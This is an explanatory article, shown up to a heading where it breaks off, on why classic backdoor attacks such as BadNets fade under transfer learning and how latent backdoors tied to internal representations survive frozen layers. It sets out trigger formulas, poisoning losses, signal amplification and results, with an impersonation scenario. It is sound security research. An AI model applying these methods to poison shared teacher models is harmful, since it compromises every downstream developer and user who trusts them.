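# Why classic backdoor attacks fail under transfer learning, and which variants survive it

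## What is a backdoor attack, and what happens to a model in transfer learning?

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network's training so that the network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves whenever an input contains a particular pattern, word or phrase, called the trigger. Only the attacker knows the trigger, and anyone who tests the network on ordinary data will find that it performs well.

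Transfer learning adapts a network that someone else has already trained instead of training a new one from scratch. The original network is the teacher model and the adapted one is the student model. An attacker who hides a backdoor in a popular teacher hopes that every student will inherit it. Backdoors built for a finished classifier tend to weaken or disappear during the adaptation, but some later designs survive it.

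### A classic backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were among the first to demonstrate the attack on modern deep networks. In the longer journal version, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) started with a detector that sorts U.S. traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To carry out the attack, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in some of the training photographs of stop signs, changed the labels of those photographs from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained the detector on the altered and unaltered photographs together. "Speed limit" is the target class, the output that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

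The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, so it would pass most acceptance tests. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a careful user might notice if they had a detector without the backdoor for comparison. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the detector labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

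Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, write the stamping step as a formula:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

Here x is the original image, as a grid of pixel values. The mask m is a grid of the same size that sets the trigger's position and shape, with ones where the trigger goes and zeros elsewhere. Δ is another grid of that size, containing the trigger's pattern and colours, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Suppose a pixel has the value 40 and the trigger's value at that spot is 255. Where the mask is 0, the formula gives 1 × 40 + 0 × 255 = 40, so the pixel is unchanged. Where the mask is 1, it gives 0 × 40 + 1 × 255 = 255, so the trigger's value replaces the pixel's. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) allows mask values anywhere between 0 and 1, which produces a semi-transparent trigger.

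Stamping a trigger on a training image does no harm unless the image is also given a new label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such attacks, explains that a stamped stop sign still looks like a stop sign, so the trigger is the only feature that predicts the new label, "speed limit". Because the trigger is also easy to learn, training pushes the network to rely on it.

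The same thing is visible in the quantity that training minimises. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write it as two sums:

Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ)

θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the error on a single example. The first sum runs over clean images xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. The second runs over the triggered images x′ⱼ, every one of them with the target label yₜ. A large network has enough capacity to make both sums small at once, which is why the backdoor costs so little ordinary accuracy. The formula also makes plain what a classic backdoor is: one that ties the trigger directly to yₜ, an output label of the very model in training.

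The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker needs both to be high, because no one will use a model with poor clean accuracy.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy are both hard to interpret without a baseline. In Wenger and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, models with no backdoor had an "attack success rate" of about 10%, as expected with ten possible identities and a trigger that does nothing. The rate also depends on which triggered inputs are counted. The 90.3% in the traffic-sign example covers only stop signs, whereas Yao and colleagues count any image with the trigger on it. For clean accuracy, the natural baseline is a model without a backdoor built the same way, so Yao and colleagues report the accuracy of a student made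 from a clean teacher beside that of a student made from an infected one.

### Digital and physical triggers

A digital trigger is a change to the input data, such as altered pixels, so an attacker needs access to the image somewhere between the camera and the model. A physical trigger is an object in front of the camera, so an attacker may need only a pair of sunglasses.

Wenger and colleagues tested physical triggers on faces, using 3,205 photographs they took of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. In a model built on VGG16, a widely used image network, six of the objects reached attack success rates of 98% or more, while the earrings reached only 69%. The researchers attributed this to location, because face-recognition models depend mostly on the middle of the face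 and earrings hang at its edge. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, it fell from 99% to 81%.

A backdoor trained with a digital trigger can also respond to a physical one. Wenger and colleagues also trained models on photographs with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and people wearing the real objects activated those backdoors about as reliably as edited images did. But small changes can also stop a digital trigger from working. Li and colleagues trained a backdoor with a 3×3-pixel square in a fixed corner position. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%, and when they printed triggered images and photographed the prints, the standard backdoor failed.

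Li and colleagues tested this brittleness by changing the trigger while keeping the model the same. Transfer learning changes the model, and the trigger can still arrive exactly as the attacker designed it, so the brittleness does not explain why backdoors fail after transfer. The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues, which ties the trigger to an internal representation instead of an output label, is a direct counterexample. It also uses a digital trigger, a square in the bottom right corner covering 4% of the image, and it survives transfer.

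Wenger and colleagues' experiments with physical triggers don't show that backdoors survive transfer learning. They built their models by transfer learning, fine-tuning the last two layers of clean teacher models, but they put the triggered photographs in the student's training data. The models therefore learned the backdoor during fine-tuning rather than before it.

### How a teacher becomes a student

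Image networks consist of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The vector of activations that an input produces at an internal layer is its representation at that layer. Early layers respond to general features such as edges, and the last layer turns the final representation into a score for each class. Transfer learning exploits the fact that the general features are useful for many tasks. For a teacher with N layers, Yao and colleagues describe the standard procedure as follows:

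1. Copy the teacher's first N − 1 layers, weights included. The last layer stays behind, because its outputs are the teacher's classes and the student needs different ones.
2. Add a new, untrained output layer with one output for each class in the new task.
3. Freeze the first K layers, so that their weights cannot change.
4. Train the remaining N − K layers on the new task's data.

One of the teachers Yao and colleagues used is VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million face photographs. They froze 14 layers and trained two to make a student that recognises 65 public figures the teacher had never seen. For a student that identifies people by their irises, with only 16 images per person, they froze 15 layers and trained one. The publisher of a teacher often recommends a value of K. When Yao and colleagues wrote, tutorials from Google and Facebook both suggested training only the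 last layer (K = N − 1).

Because the student's first K layers are frozen, they remain identical to the teacher's. Any input, clean or triggered, therefore produces the same representation at layer K in both models.

Transfer learning procedures differ in how they treat the layers above the frozen ones. Gu and colleagues describe a common procedure for images in which the user keeps all the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local features, and retrains the later, fully connected layers from random values, so these layers keep nothing from the teacher. In the procedure of Yao and colleagues, copied layers that are free to change start with the teacher's weights.

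In full fine-tuning, K is zero. Training starts from the teacher's weights, but all the weights and representations can change. How far the weights move depends on the new data and on how long and how aggressively the user trains.

With low-rank adapters (LoRA), the user leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training only these numbers saves a great deal of memory. The original weights stay fixed, as they do in freezing, but the adapter changes its layer's output, so the representations shift.

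A student can also learn through distillation, in which it imitates only the teacher's outputs and copies none of the teacher's weights.

Users mix these methods. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, describes a developer who froze the image encoder of Florence-2, a vision-language model, and trained its language part with LoRA. The study also found that demand for fine-tuning is widespread and concentrated on smaller models, which more people have the hardware to train, and that parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA still cause compatibility and performance problems.

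The available data on how people adapt models is rough. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that the use of parameter-efficient fine-tuning had grown 1.4-fold. It also found that organisations which fine-tune or repackage other developers' base models had surged in popularity. Adapters are therefore becoming more common, but the growth rate doesn't show how many student models keep frozen layers, how many use adapters and how many have had every weight updated.

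Models are also adapted repeatedly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations, copies that store the same weights at lower precision. A backdoor in a model like this may go through several rounds of later training or none.

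### What the attacker controls

Whether a backdoor has to survive anything depends on where the attacker gets in.

| Point of access | What the attacker can change | What stays with the user |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model from an outside trainer, as in the outsourced setting of Gu and colleagues | The training data, the training settings and the weights | The architecture and a private test set |
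| The teacher's pre-training data, as in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues | Some of the examples from which the teacher learns | All of the fine-tuning |
| The released teacher, as in Yao and colleagues | The teacher's weights, before the user downloads it | The student's data and training |
| The student's training data, as in Wenger and colleagues | Some of the examples used in the adaptation | The training process and the choice of teacher |

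The main case here is an attacker who modifies only the teacher. The user downloads it, adapts it on their own clean data, and deploys the resulting student. For the attack to work, the backdoor must persist, meaning it survives later training on data that contains no trigger. Gu and colleagues define the attacker's goal by comparing two students adapted in the same way, one from the malicious teacher and one from an honest teacher. The malicious teacher's student must be accurate on the new task, and its output on triggered inputs must differ from that of the honest teacher's student. This standard is sensible because a trigger that covers part of an image may also reduce the accuracy of the honest teacher's student.

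The attacker never sees the student's training data and cannot choose how the user trains. Yao and colleagues assume, however, that the attacker can collect some examples of the target class, and that the user will follow the published advice on which layers to freeze. The attacker publishes this advice with the teacher, and it looks no different from the advice that accompanies a teacher without a backdoor.

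In exchange, the attacker can reach many models through a single base model. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) counted the fine-tuned descendants of 4,121 base models and found that 52 of them, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all the fine-tuned models. The count relies on tags and model names, so it misses some descendants, but such a large skew is unlikely to be an artefact of labelling. A persistent backdoor in one of those 52 could reach thousands of student models whose developers trusted the base model they downloaded.

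## Why does a classic backdoor stop working when the model is adapted to a new task?

A classic backdoor needs a part of the network that detects the trigger, a target class among the outputs, and weights that connect the two. Transfer learning can remove any of these without removing the others, and each is lost under different conditions.

### What transfer learning takes away

The target class may not exist in the teacher. Yao and colleagues describe a teacher that recognises celebrities and a student that a company trains to recognise its employees. To pass as a particular employee, an attacker would have to put that employee's label on the triggered training images, but the teacher has no such label. Targeting a celebrity instead would not help, because the student does not have that class. The change of task causes this problem, so it arises whether the user freezes layers, trains an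 adapter or updates every weight. It does not arise when the classes stay the same, as when a company updates a traffic-sign model with newer photographs of the same signs.

The user also usually replaces the teacher's output layer with a randomly initialized one. In a classic backdoor, the last step from "trigger present" to "speed limit" depends on that layer's weights, so replacing them breaks the backdoor even if the target class exists in both tasks. For example, the U.S. and Swedish sign data that Gu and colleagues used both include a "warning" class, but the student's "warning" output keeps none of the teacher's output weights. Language models often keep their output layer when they are adapted, so their backdoors can avoid this problem.

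Finally, clean training can change the weights that detect the trigger if they are in layers the user doesn't freeze. In a network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign network, partly, they believed, because signs and stickers appear there at many sizes and angles. Instead, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A user who froze the first few layers and trained the rest would leave the digit filters unchanged but could alter the traffic-sign neurons.

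| How the user adapts the teacher | Is the target class missing? | Is the old output layer gone? | Can the trigger detector change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers, new output layer | Often, if the task is new | Yes | Only above the frozen layers |
| Full fine-tuning, new output layer | Often, if the task is new | Yes | Yes |
| Low-rank adapter, new output layer | Often, if the task is new | Yes | The original weights stay fixed, but the adapter can change the response |
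| Further training on the same classes, old output layer kept | No | No | Yes, unless the user freezes it |

A distilled student inherits neither the detector nor the connection directly.

### A toy example

Suppose one neuron in the frozen part of a teacher detects the trigger. Its activation, h, is 0 on every clean image and 5 on every triggered one. The output layer has three classes, A, B and C. For each class, it multiplies h by a separate weight and adds the result to that class's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

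Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. With the standard loss for classification, the gradient of the weight between this neuron and a class is:

(p − y) · h

Here p is the probability the network gives the class, and y is 1 if the class is the image's label and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weight opposite to the gradient.

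This rule creates the backdoor in the teacher. Suppose the target class is B, and the half-trained teacher gives a triggered image the probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The image is labeled B, so the gradients are 5 × (0.5, 0.2 − 1, 0.3) = (2.5, −4, 1.5). Training therefore raises the weight for B and lowers the other two. After enough triggered images, the neuron alone can make the teacher predict B.

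The student has a new output layer and is trained only on clean images. The neuron's activation h is 0 on those images, so the gradient for each of its three weights in the new layer is (p − y) · 0 = 0, however wrong the predictions are. These weights keep their random starting values, say (0.1, −0.2, 0.3), while training improves the other weights. On a triggered image, h is 5 and the neuron adds (0.5, −1.0, 1.5) to the class scores.

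Whether the trigger changes the answer depends on the image. If the clean scores are (3, 1, 0), the trigger changes them to (3.5, 0, 1.5) and the answer is still A. If the clean scores are (1.0, 0.8, 0.5), they become (1.5, −0.2, 2.0) and the answer changes from A to C. The trigger raises C's score the most only because 0.3 happened to be the largest of three random numbers. If the user had started from different random values, it could have raised another class's score the most. The attacker has a one-in-three chance of getting the class they wanted. In a student with 65 classes, like the face-recognition model of Yao and colleagues, the chance would be one in 65.

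In practice, some users start the new output layer at zero, so this neuron adds nothing. Others use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Shrinking by 0.01% per step leaves only about 37% of an otherwise untrained weight after 10,000 steps, so the disturbance fades. Also, few neurons are exactly 0 on every clean image, so most neurons' output weights get some training from the clean images that activate them.

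The zero gradient also depends on the student's data containing no triggers. If an attacker adds triggered images to that data, h is 5 on those images and the student learns a new connection just as the teacher did. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested classic triggers in this setting by training 11,120 backdoored models through transfer learning. They used four image architectures, three datasets and four proportions of poisoned images. They also varied the size, position and colour of simple patch triggers like those in BadNets, and included two attacks with less visible triggers.

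The size of the trigger mattered more than the proportion of poisoned images, and AlexNet, the oldest of the four architectures, was the most resistant. But Abad and colleagues gave the attacker access to the adaptation data, so their results measure how easily a student learns a classic trigger, not whether a trigger learned by the teacher survives clean training. Transfer learning doesn't prevent a classic backdoor if the attacker can still supply triggered examples.

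### From U.S. to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested a backdoor under transfer learning. They took a backdoored network trained on U.S. traffic signs and adapted it to classify Swedish ones, as a user might. They kept the convolutional layers, widened the output from three classes to five, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they put a clean U.S. network through the same procedure. (Goldblum and colleagues later described the user as retraining only the final layer, which understates how much of the original network was replaced.)

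The malicious teacher probably had the random-target version of the backdoor, because Gu and colleagues compare that version's activations with the student's. They had trained it to give triggered signs a randomly chosen wrong label instead of always labeling them "speed limit". The backdoor was very effective before the transfer, when the teacher classified only 1.3% of triggered U.S. signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a clean network on the same images.

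The table gives the students' accuracy on Swedish signs, in per cent. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the malicious student loses than the honest student when the trigger is present.

| Type of sign | Honest, clean | Honest, triggered | Malicious, clean | Malicious, triggered | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 14.0 |
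| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 14.8 |
| Average reported | 72.7 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 10.8 |

The trigger lowered the malicious student's average accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest student's by 2.5. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 11 points, and the rest is the drop expected from covering part of a sign. Without the honest student for comparison, the backdoor's effect on warning signs would look much larger than it is, because the malicious student lost 22.6 points on them and the honest student, which has no backdoor, lost 17.3.

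Most of the backdoor's effect still disappeared. On triggered U.S. signs, the malicious teacher was 80.7 points less accurate than an honest network. On triggered Swedish signs, the two students' accuracy differed by 8.6 points. The tasks have different images and numbers of classes, so the ratio of these gaps doesn't show exactly how much of the backdoor survived, but the drop is much too large for those differences to explain.

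The trigger detector survived the transfer. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the neurons which fired only on triggered U.S. signs also fired on triggered Swedish ones. As in the toy example, the frozen layers still signal that the trigger is present, but the new output weights were never trained to respond to it. The real network is more complicated because the user replaced three layers. The zero-gradient argument applies to the connections into the lowest new layer, which has 4,096 neurons. Each of these neurons receives a more or less random amount of the trigger signal, and the two layers above, trained only on clean images, turn that mixture into class scores. The outcome is even harder for an attacker to predict than (0.5, −1.0, 1.5).

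Gu and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, and the two students differ by 13.7 points on clean mandatory signs, where no trigger is involved. Differences of that size in individual classes could easily be noise. The average effect is more believable because it grew steadily when the researchers amplified the trigger signal.

### Amplifying the signal

To strengthen the backdoor, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights and biases of the teacher's trigger neurons by a factor k and repeated the transfer. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive or 0 otherwise. Multiplying the weights and the bias by k therefore multiplies the output by k. In the toy example, k = 20 would raise the neuron's activation from 5 to 100. With the same random output weights, it would add (10, −20,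 30) to the scores, enough to override almost any clean prediction.

| Strengthening factor k | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

At k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs is 25.1 points below the honest student's 70.2%. This appears to be the source of the 25% drop that Gu and colleagues report in their abstract, so that figure is for a strengthened backdoor rather than an ordinary one.

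The attack also lowers clean accuracy more than they suggest. They describe the loss at k = 20 as 3%, but by their own figures accuracy falls from 74.9% to 68.3%, a loss of 6.6 points. Even compared with the honest student's 72.7%, the loss is 4.4 points. At k = 100 it is 13.3 points, and a user who tried more than one teacher would probably choose a different one. An attacker has little reason to raise k past 50 anyway, because clean and triggered accuracy then fall by almost the same amount and the difference between them stays at about 28 points.

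A neuron that outputs exactly 0 on clean images still outputs 0 after multiplication by k, so strengthening a perfect detector would not change clean accuracy. Since clean accuracy falls, some of the detector's neurons must respond at least weakly to ordinary signs, and a large k turns those weak responses into substantial errors. Gu and colleagues describe the neurons as active if and only if the trigger is present, but they base this on activation maps averaged over many images, which can hide occasional activity.

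### Losing control without losing the effect

A strengthened backdoor substantially lowers the student's accuracy when the trigger is present, but the attacker still doesn't choose the student's answer. Gu and colleagues report only accuracy for the Swedish experiment, so we can't tell how the wrong answers were distributed. If the trigger at k = 100 sent every sign to the same class, accuracy would equal that class's share of the test images, and a share of about 31% would produce the reported result. Errors scattered over all five classes could produce it too. The toy example, with its single new layer, suggests that a very strong signal would consistently favour one class. An attacker who could query the finished student might then discover which class it was, but could not have selected it in advance.

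Whether the backdoor has survived therefore depends on what the attacker wanted. Gu and colleagues count any difference from the honest teacher's student, so by their standard the attack on Swedish signs partly succeeded. The attack success rate counts only predictions of the attacker's chosen class, and a classic backdoor cannot steer the student toward that class. What is left of the backdoor may be enough for someone who wants a sign detector to make more mistakes, but it won't be enough for someone who wants a door camera to mistake them for a particular employee.

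This difference explains why researchers' descriptions of the same phenomenon seem to contradict each other. Gu and colleagues concluded that backdoors persist when users adapt a model to a new task. In the slides for a talk on *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Yao, Li and colleagues described a backdoor in the teacher as "wiped out" by transfer learning. Li (2019), in the abstract of a presentation with the same title, wrote more moderately that customising a teacher disrupts hidden backdoors and greatly reduces their impact in practice. Li's description best matches the Swedish results. "Wiped out" is reasonable if it refers to targeted control, but in the main paper Yao and colleagues base their argument for it on how classic backdoors work, and the attack success rates they report there are for latent backdoors.

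### When every weight can change

In the Swedish experiment, the user's training did not update the convolutional layers that contained the detector. Full fine-tuning can change those layers, but it doesn't necessarily change the detector's own weights. If the toy neuron outputs 0 because its weighted sum is negative on every clean image, a tiny change to its input weights still leaves the output at 0, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Clean training can then affect the neuron only by changing the layers that feed it.

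Suppose the neuron computes h = max(0, 2a₁ + a₂ − 3), where a₁ and a₂ are features from the layer below. A triggered image produces the features (3, 2), so h = 6 + 2 − 3 = 5. A clean image produces (1, 0.5), which gives −0.5 before the cut-off, so h = 0. Fine-tuning adjusts the lower layer for the new task, and the same triggered image now produces (1.5, 1). This gives h = 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, a fifth of the original signal. If the features were (1, 0.8), the sum would be negative and the neuron would stop responding to the trigger. Nothing in the clean data keeps this response fixed, so it can drift even when training on the clean task does not directly push the weights to remove the backdoor.

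Such changes can disable even a latent backdoor, which avoids the problems of the missing class and the discarded output layer. When Yao and colleagues planted one at the 14th of 16 layers, its success rate fell to 0% if the user trained any earlier layer.

By 2020, the prevailing view was that fine-tuning an entire model left an ordinary backdoor "virtually eliminated", as Goldblum and colleagues wrote in their survey, citing work from 2017 and 2018. They listed backdoors that persist through such training as an open problem, because even attacks designed for transfer learning failed to survive it. They also observed that attackers generally still had to make strong assumptions about how the user would fine-tune. Later attacks worked on this open problem.

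In the same survey, however, Goldblum and colleagues reported one attack whose effects persisted after fine-tuning on clean data. It targeted federated meta-learning, in which many participants jointly train a model to pick up new tasks from a few examples. They were also more cautious when discussing fine-tuning as a defence, writing that the network "may eventually" forget the backdoor. They noted that fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage the model's ordinary performance, so a user with little data can't just train for longer to be safe.

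Forgetting is easier to study when the task stays the same. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) examines models whose owners fine-tune them periodically because the incoming data drift over time. If a model keeps its classes and output layer through these updates, the backdoor keeps its target class and its original connection to that class, so only changes to the weights can weaken it. The study measures "survivability", how well a successfully planted backdoor withstands later updates, and tests how it varies with the attack, the data drift and the way the owner updates the model. It then proposes training strategies, based on these results, that reduce survivability further.

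In models of this kind, backdoors fade gradually once the attacker stops supplying poisoned data. Enough clean training may leave a backdoor "virtually eliminated", but a user who fine-tunes briefly or at a low learning rate may stop well before that point.

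## How does a latent backdoor survive when the early layers are frozen?

Freezing layers can preserve a classic backdoor's trigger detector, but the attacker still loses control of the student model because the target class is missing and the output layer is new. Yao and colleagues designed the latent backdoor to avoid both problems.

In the slides for their conference talk, Yao and colleagues illustrate the attack with a doctoral candidate who wants to approve her own thesis. Her department plans to install face recognition by adapting a public teacher model that recognises celebrities. The teacher has no output for her adviser, Ben, but he is sure to be one of the people the department's system recognises. The candidate has no access to the department's data or training. However, she can collect photographs of Ben and alter the teacher before the department downloads it.

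### A trigger without a label

The teacher has no label "Ben", but it still computes a representation for his face, as it does for every face it receives. The candidate therefore ties her trigger to that representation. She changes the teacher's weights so that any face with the trigger on it produces nearly the same representation, at some internal layer, as a clean photograph of Ben.

The attacker also chooses that layer so that the department won't change it. Kₜ is the layer at which the representations match, and K is, as before, the number of layers the user freezes. The match depends only on the weights in layers 1 to Kₜ, so if K is at least Kₜ, the student receives all of those weights exactly as the attacker left them.

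The wording of the student's labels makes no difference. Li (2023), one of the attack's designers, points out in the thesis *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* that a backdoor aimed at Elon Musk works whether the student labels him "Musk" or "Tesla Founder".

To build the backdoor, the attacker replaces the teacher's output layer with one that includes the target and some other people, then retrains the teacher on clean photographs of them all. This step matters most when the student's task differs from the teacher's, such as when a company adapts a face model to recognise irises. The attacker then computes a trigger pattern suited to the target and adjusts the weights to produce the match. Finally, they put the original output layer back, so the released teacher recognises the same celebrities as before. Li adds that the attacker can retrain this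 last layer, because its old weights no longer fit the altered layers beneath it.

### The two-term loss

While producing the match, the attacker minimises this quantity for each training image:

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F^Kₜ(x′), φ)

The first term is the ordinary classification error, where x is a clean image, y is its true label in the temporary task, and F(x) is the network's prediction. In the second term, x′ is the same image with the trigger added, and F^Kₜ(x′) is its representation at layer Kₜ (the superscript is not an exponent). The vector φ stands for the target class, D measures the distance between two representations, and λ is the weight on the second term.

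The attacker chooses φ to be the vector with the smallest total distance to the representations of the target's clean photographs. Yao and colleagues measure the distance D by mean squared error, which makes φ the average of those representations. If a neuron has the values 3, 4 and 5 on three photographs of Ben, its entry in φ is 4.

The attacker needs both terms. Training on the second alone could produce a network that outputs φ for every image, with or without the trigger, and is useless as a teacher. The first term prevents this by training the network to tell clean photographs of different people apart, which it can't do if they all have the same representation.

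Unlike the loss for a classic backdoor, the second term doesn't involve the output layer that the user will throw away. It has no gradient for any layer above Kₜ, so it changes only weights that the attacker expects the user to keep.

### How the student completes the backdoor

Suppose the representation at layer Kₜ has only two activations. Clean photographs of Ben produce about (4, 1), which is φ, and clean photographs of a colleague, Ann, produce about (1, 4). Before the attack, adding the trigger to a photograph of Ann doesn't change its activations, so their mean squared distance from φ is ((1 − 4)² + (4 − 1)²) / 2 = 9. After the attack, the triggered photograph produces (3.8, 1.2), and the distance is 0.04.

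The department now adds a new output layer and trains it on clean photographs of its staff. Unlike the trigger neuron in the previous section's example, the relevant neurons here are active on the clean photographs of Ben, so training changes their output weights. If the untrained student gives Ben a probability of 0.5 on one of these photographs, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight between the first activation and Ben's output is (0.5 − 1) × 4 = −2, so training raises the weight.

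Suppose training ends with the weights (2, −1) for Ben and (−1, 2) for Ann. A clean photograph of Ben scores 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 for Ben and −4 + 2 = −2 for Ann. The triggered photograph of Ann scores 7.6 − 1.2 = 6.4 for Ben and −3.8 + 2.4 = −1.4 for Ann, so the student identifies her as Ben. The department has completed the backdoor by training on correctly labelled photographs, and it can't avoid doing so if it wants the system to recognise Ben.

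### What the lemma requires

Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that a latent backdoor will "with a high probability" become a working one if the user freezes at least the first Kₜ layers and the target is one of the student's classes. In their proof, the frozen layers give triggered images and clean target images very similar representations at layer Kₜ, and the layers above receive only these representations. A student that classifies the target correctly must therefore put triggered images in the same class, however the user trains the upper layers.

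Both conditions are necessary. If K is smaller than Kₜ, the user's training can change the weights that produce the match. If the student has no class for the target, triggered images still produce a representation near φ, but the student hasn't been trained to label it Ben, and the attacker can't choose which other class the student assigns.

The proof also requires a close enough match, which is harder to guarantee. Only identical representations are certain to produce identical outputs whatever the upper layers are. If the attack on Ann's photograph had been less successful and produced (2.4, 2.6), its distance from φ would be 2.56, far below the original 9. But it would score 2.2 for Ben and 2.8 for Ann, so the student would still classify the photograph as Ann.

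How close a representation must be to φ, Ben's average representation, for the attack to work depends on the student. At φ, Ben's score leads Ann's by 9 points, and with these weights, moving the representation a distance of 1 reduces that lead by at most about 4.2. Ben therefore still outscores Ann at every representation within a straight-line distance of 9 / 4.2 ≈ 2.1 from φ. The point (3.8, 1.2) is within this range, at a distance of 0.3, but (2.4, 2.6) is 2.3 away, so Ben's lead is not guaranteed there. The user's training determines both the lead and the sensitivity of the upper layers, so the attacker can only make the match as close as possible and hope that the remaining error is too small to change the student's prediction.

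### Four tests

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In each one, they placed the match at the last frozen layer (Kₜ = K).

| Task | Teacher recognises | Student recognises | Layers frozen | Images of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten 0 to 4 | Handwritten 5 to 9 | 3 of 4 | 45 |
| Traffic signs | 43 kinds of German sign | 17 kinds of U.S. sign | 6 of 8 | 50 |
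| Faces | About 2,600 people | 65 other people | 14 of 16 | 45 |
| Irises | The same 2,600 faces | 520 people's irises | 15 of 16 | 3 |

They removed the attacker's target images from the student's training data, so the attacker and the user had no images in common. They then repeated each test with a single image of the target and averaged the results over 20 runs, or 16 for irises. All figures in the next table are percentages.

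| Task | Success, several target images | Success, one target image | Clean accuracy, infected teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| Traffic signs | 100.0 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces | 100.0 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Irises | 100.0 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

The accuracy figures are for attacks that used several target images. In those attacks, the student model assigned almost every triggered image to the class the attacker had chosen before that model existed.

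Yao and colleagues measured success by putting the trigger on images like those the attacker already had, such as digits from 0 to 4. They report the same success rate with triggered images from the student's own test set. The choice of images affects the baseline, however, because the digit student has only five labels and must classify every 0 as a 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 even without a trigger. If it spread such images evenly across those labels, 20% would land in the target class by chance. That hardly changes how to read the 96.6% success rate, but it makes the single-image result of 46.6% less impressive. In the other tasks, the same calculation gives about 6%, 1.5% and 0.2%.

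The single-image results also test the lemma. The digit students in those runs were 97.5% accurate on clean images, had the right layers frozen and had learned the target class, but the backdoor still failed more than half the time. The likely weak point is the match between triggered images and the target class, since one image is a poor guide to the class's average representation. Yao and colleagues also give this explanation, and suggest that the backdoor weakened less in larger networks because they have more weights to shape a representation.

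The last step of the proof fits the data less well. It implies that triggered images should receive the target label with the same probability that the student classifies correctly. But the attack's success rate reached 100% in students with accuracy between 85.6% and 91.8%, and fell to 46.6% in the most accurate ones. Overall accuracy is an average across classes, whereas the backdoor depends on how well the student has learned the target class and how closely the triggered images match it. The lemma therefore explains why the attack can work but doesn't give its success rate.

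The trigger must also suit the target. When Yao and colleagues replaced the computed pattern with 100 random ones in the traffic-sign task, attack success stayed below 20% and clean accuracy became unpredictable. Li reports that plain white, yellow and blue squares did worse, at less than 5.5%, which is about chance level if they were also tested on traffic signs. Yao and colleagues believe a computed trigger helps the weight adjustment because it already moves images partway toward the target's representation. Such a trigger may have some effect even on a model without a backdoor, so a test of survival needs a clean teacher for comparison.

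### The cost in clean accuracy

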